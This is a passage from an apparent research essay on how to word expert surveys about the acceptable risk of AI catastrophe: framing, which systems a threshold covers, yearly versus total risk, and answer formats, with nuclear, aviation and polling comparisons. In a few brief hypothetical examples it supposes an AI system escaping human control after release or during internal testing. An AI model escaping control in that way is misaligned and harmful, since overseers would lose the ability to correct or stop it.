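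The wording may hardly affect respondents who already have a firm answer. A person who rejects any risk of extinction will answer 0% to the risk question and 100% to the success question. Someone who has settled on 1% after years of thought may also answer consistently, with 1% and 99%. Framing effects are therefore likely to be largest among experts who have not yet decided how to weigh the reasons on both sides.

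### Choosing a wording

A survey with few respondents should use one wording for everyone, since splitting them would leave each group too small to compare. It is usually best to ask for the highest risk of catastrophe at which the respondent would let the project proceed. This measures the acceptable-risk threshold directly, even when a third outcome is possible, and makes it easy to give very small numbers. In the rewritten question, the last sentence would become "What is the highest chance of catastrophe at which you would want the panel to approve the release?"

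This wording may make respondents more cautious than the success wording would. To reduce this effect, the designer can show respondents what their answer implies and let them change it. If the chance of "neither" is fixed at 10%, a respondent who enters a 1% chance of catastrophe would see "You would approve the release with an 89% chance of success, a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of neither."

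A larger survey should randomly give half its respondents the success wording and half the risk wording, and keep everything else the same, including the benefits, the alternative and the chance of "neither". The designer should record the first answers before showing anyone what they imply, because the answers of respondents who have seen both wordings can't be used to measure the effect of one. Also comparing "proceed" with "stop" wording would require four groups, and is worth doing only if each group would still be large enough to compare.

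Researchers should report the results for each wording separately. AI Impacts gave its two kinds of timing question equal weight in a combined forecast because nobody knew which was more accurate. Later events can't show which wording gives the more accurate threshold, and an average could describe a view that few respondents hold. Suppose the median accepted risk is 1% under the risk wording and 4% under the success wording. The typical respondent would reject a project with an estimated risk of 15% under either wording. If the estimate is 2%, the typical answer depends on the wording, so a report should not claim that experts would approve or reject the project.

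## Stating which AI systems the number covers

When a respondent answers "95%", the researcher still needs to know which AI systems have to succeed. The answer could cover one model, all the models in one project, everything one developer builds, the first transformative system, or every such system anyone ever builds.

Suppose an expert requires a 95% chance of success, and developers plan ten AI systems whose failures are independent. If she applies the 95% to each system, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If she applies it to all ten together, each system needs about a 99.5% chance of success, which allows it about a tenth as much risk as when she applies the 95% to each system.

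The difference grows with the number of systems. Suppose ten developers each run two projects, with five models per project. Each of the 100 models either succeeds or causes a catastrophe, independently of the others.

| What the 95% applies to | Risk allowed for each model | Chance that all 100 models succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | 5% | 0.6% |
| Each project | 1% | 36% |
| Each developer | 0.5% | 60% |
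| All 100 models together | 0.05% | 95% |
| The first model only | 5% for the first, no limit on the rest | Depends on the rest |

A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release needs a number for that model. Someone worried about humanity's survival cares about the total risk from all models, but no existing body decides on all of them at once. A single worldwide project would reduce this mismatch. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the board of such a project set acceptable risk thresholds for the models it develops. The board would still have to decide whether a threshold applies to each model or to all of them combined.

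### When one system's outcome affects the others

The 99.5% figure assumes that the ten systems fail independently. If they would all fail together or not at all, a 95% chance of success for each would be enough, and many real cases probably lie in between. Suppose the ten systems have a 4% chance of sharing a fatal flaw, and each also has a 0.1% chance of failing for its own reasons. Each system then carries a risk of about 4.1%, eight times what the independent calculation allows, yet the chance that all ten succeed is still 95%. Halving the shared risk would raise that chance to 97%, while removing all the separate risks would raise it only to 96%. If experts think most of the danger comes from a shared safety technique, asking what risk they would accept from that technique may be more useful than asking about each system.

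Some people expect the first success to determine what happens afterwards. Yudkowsky's "pivotal" task, for example, would stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. If the first of the ten systems has a 95% chance of success, and success removes all later danger, the overall chance of success is also 95%. If the first success cuts the risk from each of the other nine systems from 5% to 0.1%, the overall chance is about 94%. If it leaves their risk unchanged, the overall chance is 60%. A success could even make later failures more likely, by showing careless rivals that the technology works.

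The acceptable risk may also differ between the first system and the tenth. An expert might accept a 5% risk from the system that first cures most diseases, and almost no risk from a later one that adds little. Survey writers who ask about "an AI system" should therefore tell respondents which systems already exist.

Competition between developers creates a similar problem. The online post *marginal risk is bs* argues that, with three to ten frontier AI developers, one developer's contribution should be only three to ten times smaller than the total risk. Its author doubts that this reduction would make an unacceptable extinction risk acceptable.

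A commenter replied with an example in which one developer contributes far less. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building superintelligence, and whichever builds it first determines humanity's fate. Each has a 10% chance of making its system safe. The total risk of catastrophe is 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so stopping one developer would remove only about a thirtieth of the risk. The post's author agreed that the original calculation was too simple.

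Someone who accepts the commenter's example might let the third developer proceed, because stopping it alone would achieve little, but still want an agreement that stops all three. If she answered a survey question about only the third developer, she would seem to tolerate an enormous risk.

### Definitions that spoil the answers

A question about the first transformative system needs a definition that respondents can apply. One survey on attitudes to AI safety defined transformative AI as systems able to "qualitatively transform society in a way as large as the industrial revolution". A user of the forum where the survey appeared objected that computing had arguably done this already, and that the machine learning behind Google or Facebook might count as transformative AI.

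The user showed how this could distort the answers. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 40% chance that something already in existence meets the definition. If nothing does, she sees a 20% chance that something will within eighty years. Her forecast for the eighty years is

40% + 60% × 20% = 52%

Her forecasts for shorter periods lie between 40% and 52%. The survey offered a fixed list of probabilities, so she would choose 50% for every period. A researcher would probably conclude that she expects transformative AI almost immediately or never, even though most of her 50% comes from her doubt about what the term means.

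The same confusion would be harder to detect in a threshold question. A respondent who thinks social media algorithms already qualify might accept a 5% risk because she is imagining another product of that kind. The forum user suggested adding an "already exists" option, perhaps with a separate one for systems that exist in secret. A threshold survey could ask whether any current system meets the definition, and separately report the answers of respondents who say yes.

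The forum user also pointed out that the survey mixed transformative AI and AGI in one set of questions, although the user's answers for the two were very different. Another question asked whether AGI would benefit humanity if someone developed it today. The word "today" changed which developer the user had in mind, because the user reasoned that AGI finished today without any public sign of it would have come from a secret project, perhaps a military one with few safeguards.

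If a threshold defines AI by its effect on society, a regulator also cannot tell before a release whether the threshold applies, because nobody can observe the effect until afterwards. A definition based on what the system can do avoids this problem, but it has to be narrow enough. Schuett and colleagues defined advanced AI as highly capable models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This definition was adequate for asking whether outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, but it covers both an ordinary chatbot and a superintelligence, and an expert could accept very different risks from each.

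*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed one. A survey designer could test a question in a similar way before the survey, by giving a few experts descriptions of ten systems and checking whether they agree on which ones the question covers.

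### How nuclear and aviation regulators name the unit

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for no more than one accident that damages a reactor's core in every 10,000 reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year, so the unit specifies both the machine and the time. If 100 reactors each had exactly this accident rate, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 1% per year.

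According to the NRC's *Regulatory Background on Multiunit Risk*, the NRC's draft limits on danger to the public in the early 1980s applied to each site. Some commenters objected that a reactor would face tighter requirements merely because it shared a site with others. The NRC did not want to penalise such sites, so it applied the limits to each reactor instead.

This treats all reactors equally, but someone living beside three reactors faces more danger than someone living beside one. The change also left the NRC with no regulatory reason to estimate the total risk of a site, although 35 American sites had two or three working reactors when it wrote the document. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC had planned to study how an accident at one reactor might affect others nearby, but the commissioners dropped the work because they saw "minimal value for improved safety".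 In 2011, a single earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan.

Stutzke (2014) lists several ways an accident can involve more than one reactor, including shared support systems, fires or floods that spread, and operators' actions. NRC analysts later had to identify these connections to estimate the combined risk of a two-reactor site. Nuclear Engineering International quotes Susan Cooper of the NRC as saying that "just adding" the risks of the two reactors gave no new insights.

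An older NRC rule on how far reactors must be from people has a simple way to handle shared causes. If an accident in one reactor would not start an accident in another, the operator calculates the distances for each reactor separately. If the reactors are connected closely enough for one to endanger another, the operator must assume that they all release radiation at once. A question about AI could similarly treat models that rely on the same safety technique as a single unit.

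Aviation regulators express their limits per flight-hour, so the total allowed risk rises with the amount of flying. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, faults in aircraft systems caused about four accidents per 10 million flight-hours, and the new target was fewer than one. The industry assumed that a large aircraft has 100 possible types of fault that could each cause a fatal accident, so it divided the target by 100 and limited each type to a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. The limit for all of an aircraft's systems together is 100 times higher.

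Even a tiny limit on the probability of each fault can allow several disasters across a fleet. According to the training company Sassofia (2024), European rules treat a fault as "extremely improbable" if it is not expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. If those aircraft fly 50 million hours in total, a fault with a probability of one in a billion per hour has about a 5% chance of ever occurring. With 100 such faults, the expected number of accidents is five. Airlines can learn from five crashes and keep operating, but nobody could learn from an extinction. A risk limit for each AI system is therefore not enough without an estimate of how many systems there will be.

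Aviation regulators use other requirements alongside the number. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, covers common causes of failure separately, and the underlying regulation requires that no single failure be catastrophic. The FAA also exempts emergency evacuation equipment from the probability requirement, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate its probability. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

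AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour. Counting each model equally would treat one with a billion users the same as one that is never released. In the public consultation by Schuett and colleagues, 14 of the 45 participants suggested thresholds that depend on where a system is used and how many people it reaches. Such thresholds would suit accidents during ordinary use, but not a model that could escape during internal testing, before it has any users.

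### Dividing a total among developers

Koessler and colleagues point out that the fewer scenarios a threshold covers, the stricter it should be. Their example is rocket launches, where a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards corresponds to a combined limit of about 1 in 10,000. For AI, they suggest measuring risk over 12 months, but they leave open how to count competitors' systems and give no rule for dividing a total among developers.

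*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes how a single developer could divide its total risk tolerance among different capabilities, like a budget. For example, a company that wants to improve its models' coding might allow more risk of cyberattacks and less risk of other harms. Experts would advise on the division, considering the expected benefits of each capability.

Sharing a budget between companies is harder. Suppose a government allows a total risk of 1% and gives ten companies equal shares of about 0.1%. If another company enters the market, either the existing ones must become safer or the total must rise. A company could also split itself in two to claim a second share. Giving larger shares to companies with more users would avoid this, but it would let the biggest companies take the most risk. Experts also disagree about whether the same thresholds should apply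 to all models. Schuett and colleagues found that private-sector participants leaned against separate thresholds for openly available models (−0.42), while the other participants leaned in favour (0.52).

Some developers instead judge their risk by comparison with other systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a company that considers a model's risk critical if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios. Read literally, if two companies build models that enable the same attack, neither model's risk is critical.

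GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines the similar idea that a company can weaken its safeguards when a competitor's are already weaker, because the total risk would hardly change. GovAI objects that this is true only under certain conditions. Accidents such as harmful medical advice probably increase with the number of users, so a second careless company would add to the total. A company might also wrongly conclude that its competitor's safeguards are weaker. An expert who accepts "no more risk than competitors impose" therefore sets no limit on the total risk.

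A shared limit still seems far off. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that AI companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. It warns that one company's safety measures work less well if others do not adopt comparable ones, and proposes a way to translate the companies' different wordings into numerical standards that auditors could check. Common standards would make companies easier to compare, but the total risk could still grow with every company that met them. Most companies also use capability thresholds, so there is often no number to divide. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons are too vague to enforce consistently.

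### Whether respondents notice the number of systems

People can ignore a question's scope even when it is clearly stated. *Scope insensitivity* is the tendency for people's answers to change too little when the number of things at stake changes. In an experiment by Desvousges and colleagues, separate groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. *Scope Insensitivity* reports answers of $80, $78 and $88, so people would pay only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds. They may have pictured a single oil-soaked bird and decided how much that image was worth to them.

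The main objection is that this experiment is not typical. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson disputes the claim that few independent tests of scope insensitivity exist. He counts more than 30 that compared separate groups, and argues that people often respond to scope. A later survey found a partial response, with people willing to pay 1,869 Norwegian kroner to avoid a very large oil spill and 1,086 to avoid a small one, but the differences between other sizes of spill were not statistically clear.

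Neither the AI Impacts surveys nor the survey by Schuett and colleagues varied the number of AI systems in a question about acceptable risk, and no known experiment has done so. The studies of birds and oil spills measured what people would pay, so they can only suggest that AI researchers might name similar thresholds for one system and for each of ten.

If each of ten systems would cure a different disease, an expert who weighs benefits against risks might reasonably set almost the same risk threshold for each as for a single system. But if the ten together bring no more benefit than one, a respondent with a fixed limit on the total risk should accept about a tenth as much from each. An experiment on scope insensitivity therefore has to keep the total benefit the same when it changes the number of systems.

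To limit the rewritten question to one release, the designer could add "Your answer applies only to this system. The panel will judge any later system separately." A version about the total could say:

> The panel is considering ten such systems from different companies and will approve all of them or none. What is the highest chance of at least one of them causing a catastrophe at which you would want the panel to approve them?

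The survey could then show respondents how much risk their answer allows from each system, both if the failures are independent and if all ten systems would fail together.

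## Asking per year or over the whole period

An expert who answers "1%" to a question about acceptable risk could mean 1% a year or 1% in total. If the risk is the same every year, 1% a year comes to about 39.5% over 50 years, while 1% over 50 years comes to about 0.02% a year. The total also grows with the length of the period.

| Risk per year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
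| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in a million |

### When a yearly limit fits the decision

A yearly limit suits an ongoing activity that someone could stop. A dam can fail in any year, and its owner can drain the reservoir if the risk rises. An AI system that ran a country's power grid would be similar, since every year it could cause an accident and its operators could decide to switch it off.

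When a risk comes all at once, as with a single launch, the question should be about the overall risk. Suppose a new system has a 10% chance of escaping human control within days of its release, and will stay under control for good if it doesn't. Spread over 50 years, this risk averages about 0.2% a year, which sounds much safer, but everyone alive on the day of the launch faces the whole 10%. A yearly figure would also have been little use to the physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere, since they too faced a risk that would come at one moment.

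Many AI projects would probably combine the two, with a burst of danger at release and a smaller risk in every later year. The simple conversion between yearly and overall risk then fails. If the risk is p₁ in the first year, p₂ in the second and so on, the overall risk after n years is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The next table compares the true total risk over 50 years with the total a researcher would get by assuming the first year's risk stayed the same every year.

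| How the risk changes | True total over 50 years | Total if the first year's risk continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| 10% in the first year, then none | 10% | 99.5% |
| 5% in the first year, halving each year | 9.7% | 92.3% |
| 0.01% in the first year, growing by a tenth each year | 11.0% | 0.5% |

The last row may be the most relevant to AI, because developers keep making their systems more capable. A respondent who accepts a 0.01% risk this year has not accepted the 1% risk that the same project would carry in its fiftieth year.

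Uncertainty about the yearly risk also changes the total. Suppose an expert thinks a system is equally likely to carry no risk or a 2% risk every year. Her forecast for the first year is 1%. Her forecast for 50 years is about 32%, lower than the 39.5% that a constant 1% yearly risk would give, because she thinks there is an even chance that the system is safe.

A yearly answer also omits how long the respondent would let the activity continue. In Jones's first model, the more cautious planner accepts a 1% annual risk but stops using the AI after four and a half years, for an overall risk of 4%. A researcher who assumed 50 years of use would report that this planner accepts an overall risk of 39.5%. The question should therefore specify the period or ask respondents when they would want to stop.

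### The seat-belt experiment

In the 1970s, few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts prevent injuries. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) suggested that motorists were thinking about one trip at a time. It estimated that about 1 in 3.5 million trips ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Someone who drives 800 trips a year for 50 years makes 40,000 trips, with about a 1% chance of a fatal accident and about a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

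Slovic and his co-authors had reason to expect that people would ignore the smaller numbers. In an earlier experiment, they had asked people to manage an imaginary farm and decide whether to insure it against each of five hazards. The average loss was the same for each hazard, because the rarer ones did more damage. Of the players, 73% insured against a hazard with a 25% chance of costing them $1,980, but only 33% insured against one with a 0.2% chance of costing them the whole farm. If people treat a small enough probability as zero, describing a danger trip by trip could make them ignore it.

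For the seat-belt experiment, the researchers recruited 38 men and 41 women through a university newspaper in Oregon. Most were students, and their median age was 21. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups, which did not differ beforehand in how often they wore belts or how effective they thought belts were. One group read the odds of death and injury for a single trip, and the other read the odds for 40,000 trips.

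| | Single-trip odds | Odds over 40,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Expected the information to change their use of seat belts | 10% (4 of 41) | 39% (all expecting to wear them more) |
| Favoured a law requiring seat belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

Afterwards, everyone saw both descriptions, and 80% found the one about 40,000 trips more convincing.

These differences are large, but the groups also read different advice. People who saw the single-trip odds read that wearing a belt was "just not necessary" and unlikely to be worth the effort, while those who saw the lifetime odds read that belts were "quite important" and likely to be worth it. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the gap came from the odds and how much from the advice. The groups were also small, with about 40 people in each, so the 24-point gap in support for a law is consistent with a true gap anywhere from about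 5 to 45 points.

Slovic and colleagues called the study exploratory. They warned that the new attitudes might not last and that people might not act on them, especially after many more trips without an accident.

As in the framing experiments, the researchers supplied the odds, so the result is only a rough guide to how people would answer a threshold question. If experts also pay little attention to small yearly risks, they will accept yearly figures that add up to more than they would accept if asked about the whole period. In the extreme case, they would answer "1%" to both versions of the question and so accept about 40 times as much overall risk under the yearly wording.

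### Later studies of accumulated risk

Slovic later worked with Norman Schwalm on seat-belt advertisements that emphasised lifetime risk. According to *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, several hundred volunteers watched the advertisements and answered questionnaires. The questionnaires have the same weakness as the earlier experiment, because people can prefer an advertisement and still not wear a seat belt.

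The same article shows how easily the two kinds of figure can be inconsistent. It gives the chance of death on one car trip as about 1 in 4 million and a lifetime as about 50,000 trips, which implies that about 1 in 80 people will die in a car accident, but it gives that figure as 1 in 140. A survey that shows respondents both a yearly and an overall figure should calculate one from the other instead of taking them from different sources.

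Floods are a closer comparison than car trips, because experts usually describe flood risk as a yearly probability. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years. In *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found that people who read about flood risk over 30 years perceived more danger than people who read about the risk over one year. In *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, De la Maza and colleagues (2019) asked people to work out the accumulated risk. The answers fell into two clusters, one far too low and the other moderately too high. People who underestimated the risk also made riskier choices about insurance.

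In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (2020), Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther ran six experiments in which people could insure against rare losses. Showing the probability accumulated over the whole period increased demand for insurance, even when people made the decision repeatedly and saw the results. But people responded less to the size of the probability when the period was longer, so a survey designer cannot assume that a 100-year figure will affect respondents twice as much as a 50-year one.

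Part of the problem is that people are bad at working out how risk adds up over time. *The Psychology of Contraceptive Surprises* (Shaklee and Fischhoff, 1990) found that many students did not realise that the cumulative chance of an unwanted pregnancy grows with each year of using a contraceptive, and those who did tended to underestimate the growth. AI researchers know how to multiply probabilities, but they may not do so during a survey.

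These studies give good reason to expect more tolerant answers when the question is worded per year, but no basis for predicting how much more tolerant, because no participants were asked for a threshold.

### Forecasts of extinction over different periods

For AI, the available comparisons come from forecasts, not from experts' thresholds for acceptable risk. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults and weighted their answers to represent the country. It estimated that 9% of adults thought AI was at least "moderately likely" to cause human extinction within 10 years, and that 22% thought so within 50 years.

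The 9% is a share of people, not a probability of extinction, so it would be a mistake to put it into the formula and predict 38% for 50 years. The increase to 22% may reflect consistent answers. A respondent who saw a steady risk of 3% per decade would expect about 14% over 50 years, and could reasonably call the first "slightly likely" and the second "moderately likely". Respondents chose labels instead of numbers, so nobody can check how many reasoned this way.

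A YouGov poll shortly beforehand had set no time limit, and 17% of its respondents called extinction from AI "very likely" while another 27% called it "somewhat likely". Rethink Priorities pointed out that some of these respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. The labels also differed between the polls, so the missing time limit may explain only part of the gap.

AI researchers seem less sensitive to a distant time limit. Their mean forecast was less than two percentage points lower when the question covered only the next 100 years, perhaps because most of them expect the danger to come within a century if it comes at all. A 10-year limit could make a much bigger difference.

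Public statements by experts often leave the period out. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. It places this beside a 10–20% estimate from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, but gives no period for Hinton's figure, so the two figures alone do not show who is more worried. If Hubinger expects nearly all of the danger in the next ten years, his total may be close to Hinton's. If a 10% risk per decade continued for a century, the total would be about 65%.

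### Russell's annual limit

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, is one of the few experts to state a limit on extinction risk per year. In pretrial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI in December 2025, he said that the risk humanity "would accept as reasonable would be closer to 1 in 100 million per year", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. Over a century, this comes to one in a million.

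Russell's reason was that the risk from AI should be no greater than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. He gave a second reason in an interview published the same month, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025). He started from an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown of one in ten million per year and concluded that, since extinction is worse, its acceptable chance must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The stricter end, one in a billion per year, comes to one in ten million over a century.

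The comparison with nuclear power depends heavily on the starting figure. American regulators aim for at most one core-damaging accident in 10,000 reactor-years, which is a thousand times looser than the figure Russell used. Dividing that goal by ten, as he did at the looser end of his range, would allow an extinction risk of one in 100,000 per year, or about 0.1% over a century. Core damage does not always harm the public, so this goal may be the wrong starting point. But dividing by ten or a hundred is also hard to justify, because extinction would kill far more than a hundred times as many people as any meltdown.

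The asteroid comparison does not have this problem, but it leaves out the benefits of a successful AI, which might cure diseases. Someone who weighs risks against benefits, as Jones and Bostrom do, could accept far more than the background risk, while someone who shares Häggström's concern about consent might find Russell's limit about right. Russell presents the figure as what humanity would accept, but in these reports he cites no survey evidence for this.

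His choice of a yearly unit also fits poorly with his own description of AI. Whitworth reports that he compares AI to a plane that the whole world boards and that will never land, so it must work perfectly forever. A yearly limit is most useful when someone can stop the activity after a bad year, but nobody can leave this plane. The total risk over a century or longer is therefore more informative for its passengers.

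Russell's comparisons between his limit and current AI show how much the period matters. In the interview, he concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Dividing a 10% extinction risk spread over a century by the two ends of his range would give exactly these factors. In February 2026, Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) quoted him as saying that "we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". That would be right if the limit were 1 in 100 million and an extinction risk of 10–50% fell entirely within one year. He gave no period for the estimates he mentioned, which ranged from 10% to 70%. An unstated assumption about when the danger comes can therefore make the same 10% forecast look 100 times worse.

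People can also drop the unit when they repeat a threshold. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, gives Russell's limit as one in 100 million, without "per year", and compares it with company leaders' estimates of about one in 10. A reader could easily take one in 100 million as the limit for all time, which over a century is a hundred times stricter than the yearly limit Russell gave in his testimony.

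### Showing both figures

If the activity continues for a known period, a survey can show respondents the yearly and overall figures together. The rewritten question about a panel would then become a question about a licence:

> The panel may license this system to operate for 50 years. It cannot withdraw the licence early. Assume that the risk of the system causing a catastrophe is the same every year. What is the highest risk at which you would want the panel to grant the licence? Enter a figure per year, and the total for all 50 years will appear beside it. You can change either figure, and the other will change to match.

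A respondent who enters a risk of 1% a year will see a total of 39.5% over 50 years. She may be horrified and lower her yearly figure to 0.02%, which brings the total down to 1%. Or she may decide that the benefits justify a total of 5% and enter 0.1% a year. The rule against withdrawing the licence is somewhat artificial, but without it she could enter 1% while planning to stop after a few years, and the total on her screen would be wrong.

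The main objection is that the display steers people. The overall figure is nearly always larger than the annual one, and the seat-belt experiment suggests that larger figures make people more cautious. Respondents may also take the invitation to change their answers as a hint that they made a mistake. On this view, someone who moves from 1% a year to 0.02% has reacted to an alarming number rather than revealed a threshold she already held.

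Showing respondents the overall figure may steer them, but leaving it out also steers them, towards accepting a total they have not considered. The yearly and overall figures describe the same risk, so a respondent who accepts one and rejects the other needs to resolve the conflict, and she can do so better than a researcher who converts her answer afterwards. Showing both figures would mislead only if the yearly risk were not constant, as with a launch, in which case the survey should ask only for the overall risk.

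The objection applies more strongly to the choice of period. A risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over 100 years but less than 10% over ten, so a designer could show the total for the longer period to get cautious answers or the shorter one to get tolerant answers. The question should therefore use the period that the decision covers, which in this example is the 50 years of the licence.

The designer can also measure how much the wording steers answers. Half the respondents, chosen at random, could enter a yearly figure first, and the other half an overall figure. The survey would save each first answer before showing the other figure. If the two groups' first answers are far apart but their final answers are close, seeing both figures has removed most of the effect of the wording. If their final answers are far apart, respondents are still influenced by the figure they entered first, and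 the researcher should report the two groups separately.

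## Choosing the form of the answer

A survey can ask respondents to state the highest risk of catastrophe they would accept, such as 0.2%, or to make choices from which a researcher can work it out. The form of the question determines how precisely the researcher learns this threshold.

| Form | Her answer | What it shows about the risk she would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Open number, "What is the highest risk you would accept?" | 0.2% | 0.2% |
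| List of ranges | "0.1% to 1%" | Between 0.1% and 1% |
| Odds, "1 in ___" | 500 | 0.2% |
| Yes or no at a fixed risk of 1% | No | Less than 1% |
| Sequence of choices | No at 1%, yes at 0.1%, no at 0.5%, no at 0.3% | At least 0.1% but less than 0.3% |

The table assumes that the expert already knows her threshold and that the form of the question does not influence it. Few experts have worked out a threshold in advance, and surveys of AI forecasts suggest that the form can change answers a great deal.

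### Open numbers, ranges and words

Asking for an open number takes only one question and lets the respondent answer as low as she likes. But she has to choose the number without help, and may settle on 1% because it is the smallest percentage people commonly use. Small numbers are also easy to enter incorrectly. Someone who types "0.01" may mean 0.01% or 1% written as a decimal, which is a hundred times more. To catch this error, the survey can display "1 in 10,000" beside the entry and ask her to confirm it.

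Ranges are quicker to answer, which is why the organisers of the Harvard survey used them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists seven, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", each with a description such as "roughly a coin flip" for 40–60%. If a threshold question used these ranges, the lowest would group people who accept a 4% risk with people who accept only one in a billion. Neighbouring ranges also shared endpoints, so someone who thought the probability was exactly 20% could choose either "unlikely" or "possible but unlikely".

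The organisers calculated averages by replacing each range with its midpoint, and found that the mean forecast rose by 6 percentage points during the event. Under this method, a move from 4% to 6% counts as a rise of 10 points, and a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change. The paper gives the median forecast after the event as 70%, but participants could only choose the range 60–80%, not an exact figure within it.

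This survey cannot show whether people give higher or lower answers when they choose a range than when they type their own number. Its audience chose ranges and gave much higher forecasts than the AI researchers who typed numbers, but the two groups and the wording of the question also differed.

Respondents can infer from the list of options which answers are normal. One online survey on AI risk offered fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, and a critic objected that this made low answers seem expected. A threshold survey needs several options below 1%, because an expert who accepts 0.5% differs greatly from one who accepts one in a million. But a respondent who sees five options below 1% may conclude that reasonable people accept very little risk. Every list has some version of this problem, so researchers should publish the full list with the results.

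Offering too few options also loses information. In an email quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the psychologist Barbara Mellers reported that verbal phrases and scales with too few categories make geopolitical forecasts less accurate, especially those of the most accurate forecasters. Nobody can score a risk threshold for accuracy, but a coarse scale would also hide the views of respondents who have thought most carefully about small risks.

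Verbal categories are even harder to interpret. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction and offered verbal answers. It estimated that 66% of adults considered this "not at all likely". In June, it asked 2,407 American adults for a percentage instead. The mean was 26% and the median 15%, and it estimated that only 13% of adults would have given exactly zero.

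If opinions had stayed the same, at least 16% of adults would have called extinction "not at all likely" and also given it a probability of 15% or more. Part of this apparent contradiction may come from the different periods the polls covered. The April poll asked about the next 10 and 50 years, while the June poll asked about extinction by 2100. Rethink Priorities does not specify which period the 66% refers to.

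The June answers also show why a single average can mislead. The most common answer was about 1%, far below the mean of 26%. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution and warns that people who answer in percentages may not fully understand what their numbers imply.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found a much larger gap when it changed the form of a question. It first asked 912 American college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

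FRI then gave the same people a new version of the question. It listed about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked participants to fill in the blank in "1 in ___". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The second figure is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

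FRI changed two things at once, so the result does not show the effect of odds alone. The examples may have taught people what small probabilities look like, or given them small numbers to copy. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, says that when FRI removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest one that remained. He thinks they may have been badly calibrated, or may only have wanted to say that the risk was very low.

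A cleaner test would show one group the same examples as percentages, with lightning at about 0.0003%, and another group no examples. In an online discussion of the result, one commenter expected odds to matter even without the examples, because people mostly see percentages between 1% and 99% but see odds used for lotteries and other rare events. Another expected the examples to matter more.

As of September 2024, FRI had not repeated the test with AI experts or with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. An FRI employee guessed that both groups would be less affected, because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an answer 600-fold. People with experience in public life may also use percentages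 carelessly. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%.

If the form of the answer affects thresholds in the same way, it could explain some of the differences between the few thresholds people have stated. The two stated as odds, Compton's supposed three in a million and Russell's 1 in 100 million per year, are far below the forum poll's 1% and Aaronson's 0.02. But people who accept only tiny risks have a good reason to choose odds, so the pattern is weak evidence that odds make anyone more cautious.

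Another problem with odds is that a larger denominator means a smaller risk. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think a 1 in 700 chance is higher than a 1 in 500 chance. It recommends avoiding comparisons between odds with different denominators. For risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals, it suggests using frequencies such as "10 out of every 100,000". It also suggests presenting a figure in more than one format.

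A threshold survey could use the same denominator for every risk and show the percentage beside each figure. For example, 1% would appear as "10,000 in a million (1%)" and 0.01% as "100 in a million (0.01%)", so the larger number would always mean the larger risk.

### Choices at stated risks

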